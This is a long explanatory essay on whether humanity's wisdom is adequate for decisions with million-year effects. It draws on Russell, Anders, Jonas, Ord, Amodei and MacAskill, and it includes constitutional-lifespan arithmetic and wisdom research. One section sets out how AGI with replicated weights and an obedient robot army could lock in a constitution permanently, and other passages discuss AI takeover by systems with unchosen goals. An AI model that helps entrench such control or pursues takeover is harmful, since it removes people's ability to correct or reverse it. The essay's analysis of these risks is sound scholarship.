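# Is humanity wise enough to make decisions that last millions of years?

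## Why do people say that humanity's power exceeds its wisdom?

A decision to fight a large nuclear war could have effects that last a million years. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, above the clouds that would otherwise rain it out, and block sunlight for a decade. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues described this mechanism in 1983. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) writes that the world could cool by more than five degrees on average, and that summer frosts and mass starvation could follow. Nobody knows whether such a war would kill everyone. But a typical species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000, so if the war did kill everyone, the people who started it would have deprived humanity of about 800,000 more years.

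Many writers doubt that humans are fit to make decisions that last millions of years. They usually say that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. The claim took its modern form after the atomic bombings of 1945, and people now make it about artificial intelligence (AI).

In this debate, knowledge means facts and techniques, such as how to build a warhead or how soot behaves in the upper atmosphere. Wisdom means good judgement about what to aim for and how to act under uncertainty, and a brilliant physicist may have little of it. A country that has both can still decide badly if it lacks institutions that turn good judgement into action. *Adequacy* means having enough knowledge, judgement and institutional capacity for a given decision, judged against its stakes and alternatives, so a town council can be adequate for a decision about a bridge but far from adequate for one about nuclear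 war.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation without recovery or a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists often say that humanity's power exceeds its wisdom, but a person can agree with that and still reject longtermism. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that people can, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across all domains. Both terms describe ability, so a system could meet either definition even if it or its owners had terrible aims.

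### From the atomic bomb to AI

In his essay *Knowledge and Wisdom*, collected in *Portraits from Memory and Other Essays* (1956), the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected most readers to agree that his age knew far more than any earlier one but was no wiser. Among the components of wisdom, he put a sense of proportion first, meaning the capacity to take account of every important factor in a problem and give each its due weight. He added an awareness of the ends of human life, and he thought the essence of wisdom was escape, as far as possible, from "the tyranny of the here and now".

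Russell argued that more knowledge makes wisdom more necessary. Knowledge and skill help people achieve their purposes, whatever those are, so people with unwise purposes do more harm the more they know. A society whose wisdom stayed the same would therefore still become more dangerous as it learned. One of Russell's own examples shows how hard it is to judge the effects of new knowledge. He thought that medicine, by cutting infant deaths in Asia and Africa, had made the food supply there inadequate, but world food production grew faster than population over the following decades.

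Russell believed that schools could teach some wisdom. His contemporary Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner, was more pessimistic. In *The Obsolescence of the Human*, published in German in 1956 and in English translation in 2025, Anders argued that human faculties have different limits. People can make a hydrogen bomb but cannot imagine what it would do, and they can kill hundreds of thousands but cannot mourn them. He called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave fire to humankind. In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, a review of the translation, Dawsey (2026) lists the forms the gap takes in the book: between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the manufactured device and the human body. In a 1957 newspaper essay, partly reproduced in English on the website Aphelis, Anders wrote that the people who control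 the bomb are also "fundamentally incompetent", through no fault of their own. If he was right, replacing foolish leaders with clever or decent ones would not close the gap, because they would have the same limited imaginations.

In the lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, Hans Jonas (1972) observed that earlier ethics dealt with actions whose effects were close by. People answered for what they did to their neighbours and left the long run to chance, fate or providence. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate, and often cannot be undone, so each generation acts in a situation for which past experience gives no guidance. Jonas argued that people therefore have a duty to gain knowledge on the same scale as these effects. But their ability to predict lags behind the technical knowledge that gives them their power, so he concluded that ignorance of the ultimate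 consequences is itself a reason for restraint, which he called the second best thing to wisdom. He later wrote a book on the same theme, *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

Jonas added a point about institutions that neither Russell nor Anders had made. Representative governments answer to present interests, and as he put it, "the non-existent has no lobby". He admitted that his argument was incomplete, because someone has to say which values should represent the future, and he thought modern science had eroded the grounds for doing so.

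Sagan supplied the image of adolescence that later writers took up. In Ord's paraphrase, he held that humanity has become powerful more quickly than it has become wise. An astronomer in the film of his novel *Contact* would like to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence", and a commentary that Sagan recorded for the tenth anniversary of his television series *Cosmos* circulates under the heading *Our Technological Adolescence*. He imagined that many civilisations reach the same dangerous stage, and that some limit their own powers and survive while others perish. In this view, the danger comes with science wherever science arises, and a civilisation's conduct determines whether it survives.

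The philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the worry in 2002 from extinction to existential catastrophe in general, and later applied it to AI. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he likened humans facing an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, to "small children playing with a bomb", a passage quoted in the forum post *Urgent: get collectively wiser*. In the book there are many children, each able to set the bomb off, and no adult nearby. The comparison understates one difficulty, because a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, would pursue aims, and a mistake about those aims would go on doing damage long after the people who made it had stopped making decisions.

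Ord estimated the risk in the talk and in his book *The Precipice* (2020). If natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, humanity's chance of surviving the 2,000 centuries it has existed would be about two in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be low, and most of the danger must come from what people have recently learned to do. Ord puts the risk at about 1% for the last century and about one in six for this one. These are his own judgements, and he says nobody can calculate such figures precisely. But a risk repeated every century compounds, even if the exact figure is somewhat different. At one in six per century, the chance of getting through four centuries is about 48%, and of getting through ten about 16%. Humanity would have to lower the risk and keep it low, and Ord argues that this requires prudence, patience and wisdom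 as a civilisation, whatever its individual members are like.

Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the leading AI company that develops the Claude models, made much the same complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. The essay opens with the scene from *Contact*. Amodei wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems have the maturity to use it. He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could be as little as one or two years away.

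Amodei doubts our systems, whereas Anders doubted our imagination. His reason is that AI is so lucrative and so useful in war that even mild restraints fail to pass. Readers may discount some of this because his company is one of those competing to develop AI. But he has watched the competition from the inside, and it is not obviously in a company's interest to tell the public that nobody is ready for its product.

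### The argument in four steps

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. Put together, they come to something like this:

1. Some choices open to people now have effects that last millions of years.
2. Choosing well in such cases takes foresight, moral understanding and institutions of a certain quality.
3. Present foresight, moral understanding and institutions fall short of that quality.
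4. So people should avoid such choices, delay them, or make them differently.

People who deny premise 1 think the effects of most actions wash out, meaning they fade until they no longer matter in expectation. Jonas described an ancient form of this belief, in which cities rise and fall, rulers come and go, and the changes cancel out, leaving the human condition as it was. Extinction is the hard case for these critics because nobody would be left to offset its effects. Their argument is stronger for choices that leave people alive and able to change course. Premise 1 requires only that some choices have lasting effects, but how widely the whole argument applies depends on how many do.

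Premise 2 conflicts with the view of Immanuel Kant, whom Jonas quotes, that ordinary intelligence is enough to know one's duty, even for someone inexperienced in the world and unable to foresee what will happen in it. Kant's view works for some choices. A head of government does not need a forecast for the next million years to see that starting a nuclear war would be wrong. But his view helps much less when every option looks decent and the options differ mainly in their remote effects, as with the question of which values to build into a superintelligence. Other critics object instead that nobody could ever foresee enough, so the standard is useless for telling good choosers from bad. Jonas comes close to conceding this when he writes that the wisdom required is beyond "man in general", and anyone who agrees with him cannot consistently advise humanity to wait until it is wise.

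Premise 3 draws two different objections. The first is that humanity tends to find the strength and wisdom it needs at the last minute, as Amodei concludes despite his doubts about present systems. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence for this. If the risk over the last century was 1%, as Ord thinks, then survival was likely anyway, so it doesn't show whether people were wise or fairly lucky.

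Dawsey, who writes as a socialist, makes the other objection. He asks where class conflict fits in a theory that blames a failing all humans share. Anders's answer was that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. He seems right that the bomb would kill people of every class, but his answer is less convincing when it comes to who makes the decisions. If a few governments and companies make the dangerous choices and profit from them, the problem may lie more in who holds power than in how wise people are in general, and the remedy would be to change who holds it.

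The step to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument as it stands, because it also needs the assumption that avoiding or delaying the choice is possible and does less harm than making it badly. In January Amodei denied that it is possible. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if the democracies stopped, the autocracies would carry on. The most he then thought feasible was to deny autocracies advanced chips, which would give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to proceed more carefully. By September 2026, though, he was calling on the whole industry to pace its progress. Ord gives a reason to doubt that avoiding the choice does less harm. He says that without further technology, humanity would probably not reach even 1% of what it is capable of. Giving up a powerful technology for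 good would then also have effects that last millions of years, and people who lack the wisdom to use the technology may also lack the wisdom to renounce it. "Avoid" therefore has the least support of the three recommendations in step 4. The case for "delay" depends on humanity growing wiser with time, which the comparison with an adolescent seems to imply.

### Humanity as an adolescent

Ord takes the comparison literally. A typical species lasts a million years, and humanity has existed for 200,000, which is equivalent to age sixteen in an eighty-year human life. By his reckoning, a four-year election cycle corresponds to about four hours, so a politician who thinks three elections ahead is planning for half a day. This conveys how short political horizons are, but the age of sixteen depends entirely on the lifespan one picks. Ord also mentions that the horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million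 years, and measured against that span humanity would be about thirteen days old. No biological fact about species shows that humanity is in a phase it will grow out of.

Teenagers grow wiser partly because their brains are still developing and partly because the same person who made a mistake has to live with it afterwards. Russell described the process as a widening of concern, from the infant who notices only its own hunger to the adult who can give weight to distant things. A species has no such continuous life. Its members die, infants replace them, and every infant starts again from hunger. Whatever humanity learns has to pass through teaching, writing, law and custom. This has worked extremely well for technique, and Ord attributes most of humanity's power to small innovations that parents handed on to children. Judgement seems to travel less easily. (Jonas did see a benefit in the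 turnover, since newcomers look at the world with fresh eyes, which no amount of accumulated experience can replace.)

The argument that humanity should delay such decisions because it is still in its adolescence has a difficulty. If wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all" over 2,000 centuries, as Ord says, there is little reason to expect much growth in one more. A defender can answer that wisdom has grown, since the scholars of antiquity seldom questioned slavery and almost everybody now condemns it. But that answer also weakens the claim that wisdom has stood still while power rose. The most defensible position is probably that wisdom grows slowly and power much faster, in which case delay helps only if people hold power back while wisdom catches up.

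Humanity also lacks the advisers that a sixteen-year-old has. Parents were once sixteen themselves, know which risks tend to kill, and can take away the car keys. Insurers can tell young drivers from millions of cases how often people their age crash. Ord remarks that nobody can run the experiment a thousand times and count how many Earths are lost, and Amodei wishes he had the aliens' answer. Past civilisations are the nearest thing humanity has to elders, and historians can learn a good deal from how they declined or recovered, but none of them had the means to end the species. Adolescents mostly become prudent by making mistakes that they survive. Humanity cannot learn that way from an existential catastrophe, so it would have to learn from smaller accidents, or from argument, before the first one happens.

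## Can a decision made now have effects for millions of years?

Sceptics think the effects of present choices will fade, mainly because human societies have changed constantly throughout recorded history.

A decision's effect can also fade even if what it produced survives. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, observe that AI might produce scientific breakthroughs that nobody would otherwise have made, or might only bring forward ones that human scientists would have reached eventually. Suppose AI finds a cure in 2030 that people would otherwise have found in 2060. The cure may last forever, but the world would have had it from 2060 anyway, so any difference after that comes only from the consequences of people being healthier during those thirty years.

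The philosopher William MacAskill answers the sceptics in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He accepts that he owes them examples of what he calls persistent path-dependence. This is an effect that could easily have gone otherwise, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the time that civilisation lasts, and predictably changes how good the future is expected to be. People can already cause very long-lasting effects, such as carbon dioxide, nuclear waste and the loss of species, but lasting a long time is not enough to qualify.

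Many sceptics who doubt that anyone can predictably influence the quality of the far future make an exception for preventing human extinction, which MacAskill thinks is weaker than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he gives better than even odds that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth stays habitable. If none did, he sees a roughly even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, the region would stay empty in a quarter of cases. Someone who considers all civilisations equally good in expectation should therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less than if nothing would replace humans. To value it more than that, they must hold that human civilisation would be better than its replacements, and this requires the kind of judgement about the quality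 of the far future that the exception was meant to avoid.

MacAskill applies the same reasoning to a takeover by AI. The AI would probably go on to build a civilisation, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that one kind of civilisation is predictably better than another. He sees no strong reason to allow that comparison but rule out one between a world dominated by the United States and a world dominated by China. To be consistent, a sceptic who rules out the second comparison must also give up the long-run case against AI takeover.

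### How low the chance of reversal must be

Suppose there is a constant chance, *h*, each year that something reverses a decision's effect. The chance that the effect lasts *T* years is then exp(−*hT*). For the effect to have even odds of lasting a million years, *h* must be about 1 in 1.4 million, because exp(−*hT*) equals one half when *hT* is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Time until half of such effects have gone | Chance of lasting a million years |
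|---|---|---|
| 1 in 26 | 18 years | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | effectively zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 1.4 million | 1 million years | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | 90% |

National constitutions belong in the top row. They are a reasonable test because the people who write them usually hope they will last, and historians know the dates. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) lists 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. It estimates that half last no longer than 18 years and only 19% last 50. The same researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median at 19 years. Its *Conclusion* notes that Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after the same number of years. He had calculated from European life expectancies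 that most of the adults alive at any one time would be dead by then. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) reports Ginsburg and Melton's finding that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years.

If half of all constitutions end within 18 years, a constitution's chance of ending in any given year is about 1 in 26. For a constitution to have even odds of lasting a million years, that yearly chance would have to be about 55,000 times lower.

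The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones objects that the worldwide figure hides large differences between regions. In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025), Jones counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America with a mean life of 43 years, and found that none of the 25 countries there had written a new one this century. His count includes the British constitution, which he dates from 1689 and which Elkins and colleagues leave out. This disagreement about how stable modern democracies are hardly matters on a scale of a million years, because even a mean life of 43 years implies a yearly chance of ending of about 1 in 43, which is more than 30,000 times too high for a constitution to be likely to last that long.

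The constant rate is a simplification. Elkins and colleagues found that the risk of a constitution ending generally falls as it ages. They estimate that 19% last to age fifty, compared with about 15% under a constant rate. But old constitutions can still be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

A constitution's lifespan may also be a poor measure of how long the things people care about last. By the time Elkins and colleagues published their paper, the Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844, and by their account its government stayed authoritarian throughout. Colombia went through several changes of regime under a single constitution. Elkins and colleagues also compared constitutions on 92 attributes and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced, so a good deal carries over even when a country starts again. Values and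 habits of government may therefore last much longer than the constitutions that express them.

But no historical record could show that anything has a yearly chance of reversal as low as 1 in 1.4 million. A custom that has survived all 5,000 years or so of written history could have a yearly chance of reversal as high as 1 in 1,700 and still have had a 5% chance of lasting this long. At that rate, it would have no realistic chance of lasting a million years. Anyone who thinks a human decision could last that long has to explain what caused past decisions to be reversed and why those causes would stop.

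### How AI could make an institution last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. MacAskill calls the paper the best discussion of the subject he knows.

By their definition, a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. A locked-in society can still change. It might alternate between boom and slump for ever, or have a government that looks quite different every thousand years, provided that some event has already narrowed its possible long-run outcomes. MacAskill prefers to talk about path-dependence because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is notable,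 so the definition has no sharp boundary.

Human institutions drift for reasons that are easy to list. The founders die. They leave their intentions in writing, which later readers interpret as they like, and they have to rely on officials who also want money, status or an easy life. MacAskill's summary of the argument supposes that, some time after AGI arrives, one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a particular constitution indefinitely. It could proceed as follows:

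1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or the designers might build every military and police robot to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from making disloyal robots, and to refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the system behaves, in many different places.
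4. From time to time it reloads the original AGI to check that the systems in daily use, which change as they learn, still have the same goals.

The first two steps replace officials who have interests of their own. The third deals with decay and accidents. Scribes and teachers make mistakes each time they pass something on, but a digital file can include extra data that lets a computer detect and repair errors, so the millionth copy can be identical to the first. Storing copies in several places makes it far less likely that all of them will be lost. If ten vaults each had a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, independently of one another, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 1 in 10^20, and copies from the surviving vaults could replace any that were lost.

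MacAskill illustrates the fourth step by imagining that Americans could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. An AI that has to learn about a changing world may change its values as it learns, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest further safeguards. The institution could brief several fresh copies of the original AI in different ways and let them argue. It could also take a majority vote among systems with slightly different histories, which would remove drift that is effectively random.

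None of this protects against an error that all the copies share. If the original misunderstood the constitution in a way that showed only in some situation 40,000 years later, every copy would make the same mistake, and a check against the original would not reveal it. Ten vaults are so safe because they fail independently, which the copies would not do in this case. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some situations may expose systematic faults, but they think a cautious institution could usually correct the design or keep its AIs away from such situations. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy or stop technological progress. But a ban on new technology could be fatal if it kept the institution on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable.

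They put their overall confidence that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to eliminate no higher than "more likely than not". This is their degree of belief that a sufficiently stable design exists, so it isn't comparable to the requirement of 1 in 1.4 million a year. If such a design exists, the yearly rate could be extremely low, and if it doesn't, the institution fails.

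Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years if it is easy to amend, but 13% if it is hard to amend. This finding may not apply to a rigid constitution enforced by an army of robots that obeyed nothing else, at least as far as internal threats are concerned. In their theory, the main danger is an ambitious president or prime minister who overthrows rules that get in his way if he cannot amend them, and he would lack the means to do this if the army obeyed only the constitution. If the founders instead chose a constitution that was easy to amend, they might preserve a procedure for millions of years while everything decided under it changed.

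Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions are feasible, but say little about how likely people are to build one. Their strongest conclusion applies to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm. Even then, powerful aliens or the eventual exhaustion of usable resources could end it. They also acknowledge that hardly anyone may want an institution that its founders could not later change, and that most people might arrive at similar values after enough thought. If so, lock-in would be possible but early decisions would matter less.

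The argument also depends on alignment, the unsolved problem of getting advanced AI to have the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution. They think that if people build powerful AI without one, the likely result is a world ruled by AI systems with goals that nobody chose. The founders of the institution would not get what they wanted, but this would not make the sceptics right that effects wash out, because the AI systems' goals might last just as long.

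### Other ways to hold on to the future

MacAskill describes several other developments that could make reversal less likely, even without an AGI-enforced constitution. He assumes that AGI is at least reasonably likely within the lifetimes of people alive today, and that it would cause explosive technological growth, so many of these developments would arrive within years or decades of one another.

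Death has always limited how long a ruler's values can prevail. Biological ageing might become treatable, and a digital mind would not age. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to closely imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without interference from abroad, such a regime might never have ended.

Even rulers who die could design their successors. Most future minds will probably be AIs whose preferences someone has chosen, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship whose population was designed to approve of it would have little need for secret police. MacAskill worries that free societies could also lose a source of moral progress if each generation could make the next one agree with it. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances largely because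 older scientists die and are replaced by younger ones with better views, and moral progress may work the same way.

People might also make themselves unable to change their minds. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party loyalist could make his loyalty permanent to prove it. These choices matter in the long term only if the people who make them stay in power for a very long time.

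Some causes of upheaval could disappear. New technologies have often destroyed old regimes, but a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face few such surprises. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. And if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. The rules for dividing up space would then have effects for as long as the stars remained useful. MacAskill thinks how to divide up space could become a practical question soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy and to the other galaxies within reach.

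People have often wanted to entrench their values. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, by contrast, Mary I ordered everybody to attend Catholic Mass, and Elizabeth I outlawed it a few years later. Both queens wanted a permanent settlement, but Mary could not control what happened after her death.

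MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or the disempowerment of humanity by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. A fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation by only about 18%, so on his view much would remain undecided in 2100. This is a personal judgement, and someone who thought AGI unlikely this century would estimate a much smaller fall. Someone who expected rival powers to keep disrupting one another's plans would also estimate a smaller one.

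### Entrenchment in stages

A regime could last a million years without having the means to do so when it takes power. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to make it very likely that they can stay for another twenty, use the twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

After *n* periods the regime has lasted 10 × (2^*n* − 1) years, or about 655,000 years after sixteen periods and 1.3 million after seventeen. MacAskill attaches no probability to each period. If the chance of surviving each one were 95%, the chance of surviving all seventeen would be 0.95^17, or about 42%. This result is sensitive to the assumed figure, rising to about 50% at 96% per period and falling to 17% at 90% and about 2% at 80%.

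If the regime has a 95% chance of surviving the first ten years, its yearly chance of reversal is about 1 in 195. The seventeenth period lasts 655,360 years, and to have the same 95% chance of surviving it, the regime would need a yearly chance of reversal of about 1 in 13 million. So the yearly chance has to halve with every period. The technologies described above might lower it a long way, but somebody who doubts that they work can't be expected to accept the doubling, which assumes that they do.

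If MacAskill is right, decisions can have lasting effects even when they are made before any technology for permanent control exists. His example is the American constitution. The founders wrote liberal values into it, and those values have survived in modified form. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built liberal principles into institutions enforced by AGI, the founders would have steered the very long-term future in a direction they would have liked. This seems possible, but it seems to overstate the founders' influence, because Americans of this century would still have to decide to preserve those values.

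### Rivals, later disasters and small probabilities

Rivalry is the most obvious reason to expect reversals to continue. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* is strongest when a single institution has no serious competitor, which does not seem to be the case today. MacAskill replies that two powers could bind themselves with a treaty enforced by AGI, if each could examine the other's military AIs closely enough to confirm that they were loyal to the treaty. He says this would be possible in principle, given better methods for understanding how such systems work internally. He also relies on weapons technology eventually favouring defence, and concedes that earlier periods when it did so were temporary. Castles and trenches both protected their owners until somebody invented a way to overcome them.

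Continuing competition could also prevent present decisions from having lasting effects, even if no one reverses them. If the groups that expand fastest always crowd out the rest, the universe may end up with the same kind of inhabitants whatever people choose this century. If there is a moral truth and people reliably converge on it, the outcome would similarly not depend on present choices, though it would be much happier. In both cases the final state could be stable, but no decision made now would have caused it.

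The philosopher David Thorstad also doubts that many actions have large, lasting effects. One reason for doubt is continuing danger, which is a problem for people who say that humanity is both very powerful and very unwise. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at Ord's one in six in every later century. Humanity would then survive five more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that average only to six. Good decisions can have effects for millions of years only if the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there. Extinction would be permanent at any level of risk, but preventing it now achieves much less if it is going to happen soon anyway.

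The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled this kind of problem in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he compared two ways of spending a million dollars. One is public health work in developing countries, which yields an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is research to prevent pandemics, which has a very small chance of averting an existential catastrophe and so of making a persistent difference. Tarsney's model includes later events that could cancel that difference, which he calls exogenous nullifying events. A civilisation that the research had saved might perish from some other cause, or a world that had suffered the catastrophe might recover.

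The model multiplies the value of civilisation at each future moment by the chance that no nullifying event has happened by then, and adds up the results over all future time. If civilisation were worth a constant amount *v* each year and the yearly rate of nullifying events were *r*, the total would be *v*/*r*. A lasting difference would then be worth 26 years of civilisation at a rate of 1 in 26, and 1.4 million years at a rate of 1 in 1.4 million. The rate matters more if the value of civilisation grows. If that value increased with the cube of time, as it might if civilisation spread through space at a steady speed, the total would be proportional to 1/*r*^4, and halving the rate would multiply it by sixteen.

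In a talk on the paper, also called *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney said longtermism turned out to be "mostly robust" to the challenge in his model. He added the serious caveat that much of the expected value of trying to influence the far future seems to come from very small probabilities of astronomically large benefits.

Suppose somebody is 99% sure that a new institution would be as fragile as an ordinary constitution, with a 1 in 26 chance of reversal each year, and gives a 1% chance to a yearly rate of 1 in 10 million. The institution's chance of lasting a million years is the average of its chances in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, which comes to about 0.9%. Averaging the yearly rates instead would wrongly suggest that it could not last that long. Its expected lifetime is about 100,000 years, nearly all of which comes from the case the person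 considers very unlikely.

Evidence that institutions have usually been fragile therefore only slightly reduces the expected duration of their effects, unless it also makes the very stable case less likely. Constitutions written and enforced by people provide limited evidence about an institution run by AGI. Some people will still refuse to let a 1% possibility dominate a decision, and will object even more strongly to a one-in-a-billion possibility doing so. They can accept all of Tarsney's arithmetic and still spend the million dollars on public health.

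## How could anyone tell whether humanity is ready?

If some choices can last for millions of years, it matters whether the people who make them are good enough at choosing. A society is good enough by an absolute standard if others could reasonably trust it with the choice. It is good enough by a comparative standard if it would choose better than whoever would choose instead, such as a rival, an AI or its own descendants.

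A society can pass an absolute standard of readiness and fail a comparative one, or the reverse. Suppose most people would accept no more than a 0.1% chance of a permanent mistake in deciding which values to build into a superintelligence. A government with a 5% chance of making that mistake fails the absolute standard, but it passes the comparative one if the only alternative is a rival with a 30% chance. A more careful government with a 0.05% chance passes the absolute standard, but it fails the comparative one if its citizens' grandchildren would have a 0.01% chance.

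Both standards are in use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes policies that leading companies have adopted to keep risks "at an acceptable level", which is an absolute standard. Amodei used the comparative standard when he said that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. The comparative standard is easier to abuse, because every competitor can believe that it is the most careful, though at most one of them can be right.

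The absolute bar for readiness depends on how large the loss from a mistake would be relative to the gain from success. Suppose a choice brings a gain *G* if it goes well and a loss *L* if it goes badly, compared with leaving things as they are, and the chance of it going badly is *p*. The expected result is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is positive only if *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and loss are equal, a society can be wrong almost half the time and still come out ahead on average. If the loss is 999 times the gain, it must be wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

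The tolerable error rate also depends on whether anyone could undo the mistake. If people could reverse 99% of such mistakes with little loss, the expected loss from a mistake would fall to about ten times the gain, and an error rate of up to 9% would be tolerable. A society that is nowhere near ready to make a permanent decision can therefore still be ready to make a reversible version of it.

### Four capacities

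Humanity's readiness is easier to examine in parts. A society needs foresight to predict what each option would lead to, moral judgement to tell which results would be good, and the ability to settle on an option collectively and carry it out. It also needs to detect and repair its errors.

Leaded petrol shows why it helps to separate foresight, collective decision-making and repair. Some public-health experts showed foresight by warning about it soon after it went on sale in the 1920s. Governments allowed it anyway, which was a failure of collective decision-making. Repair then took almost a century, until Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

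Suppose a good choice requires foresight, moral judgement and collective decision-making, and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others. About 27% of choices will then go wrong. If the society later catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only about 2.7% of its choices end badly. It can't repair an irreversible choice, so for those the figure is still 27%. Societies may be safe in ordinary life mostly because they can repair their mistakes, and that ability helps least with permanent choices.

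### Measuring wise people

Psychologists have developed several tests of individual wisdom. The best known is the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Baltes and Staudinger (2000) describe in *Wisdom*. They define wisdom as expert knowledge about the "fundamental pragmatics of life", that is, how to conduct a life and what gives it meaning. Participants think aloud about a difficult life problem, and trained raters score what they say.

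Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, compared the Berlin test with three questionnaires on which people rate themselves. They asked for nominations of particularly wise people through newspapers and radio in the Austrian province of Carinthia, and did not allow self-nominations. Of the 82 nominees, 47 took part, along with 123 controls. The problem used in the Berlin test was what a person could consider and do on realising, early or late in life, that they had not achieved what they once wanted.

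Ten trained students scored the answers of the nominees and 47 controls from 1 to 7 on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of ways to deal with its problems, attention to a person's age and circumstances, acceptance that people have different values, and handling of uncertainty. The nominees averaged 3.17 and the controls 2.62. After the researchers adjusted for education and vocabulary, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

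The Berlin test correlated only weakly with the questionnaires, at 0.23 to 0.30. Even at 0.30, one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. People mostly rated themselves in the upper half of the questionnaires' scales but scored in the lower half on the Berlin test. Glück and colleagues point out that wise people are unlikely to call themselves wise, so they may score lower on a questionnaire than smug people do.

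The top quarter of scorers were no older than everyone else on any of the four measures, and on one they were younger. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Wisdom* also reports that wisdom does not uniformly increase with age. These studies weaken the suggestion that humanity will grow wiser simply by getting older, though they don't show that teenagers fail to mature, because they compare adults of different ages.

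A person who scores high on the Berlin test may also act unwisely in a real crisis. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* reports that it is not yet clear how well such tests predict what people would do in one, and that people reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it is someone else's. This is discouraging for decisions about nuclear weapons or AI, because the people making those decisions usually have a career, a company or a country at stake.

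The low correlations suggest that researchers were partly measuring different things. In July 2019 Igor Grossmann and other wisdom researchers met in Toronto to agree on a definition. They published the result, the common wisdom model, in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). The model has a moral component and a metacognitive one, and *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) discusses how they relate. The metacognitive component, perspectival metacognition, is a way of reflecting on one's own thinking that includes intellectual humility, openness to other views and concern for more than one's immediate interests.

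A shared definition makes studies easier to compare, but it cannot show that people who fit the definition make better decisions. Researchers have begun to use less artificial problems. *Wisdom to give*, a preregistered study, asked 13,500 people in nine countries to reflect on recent conflicts in their own lives. But someone who handles a quarrel badly usually finds out within days, and nobody will get such quick feedback about a choice that lasts a million years.

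### From people to civilisations

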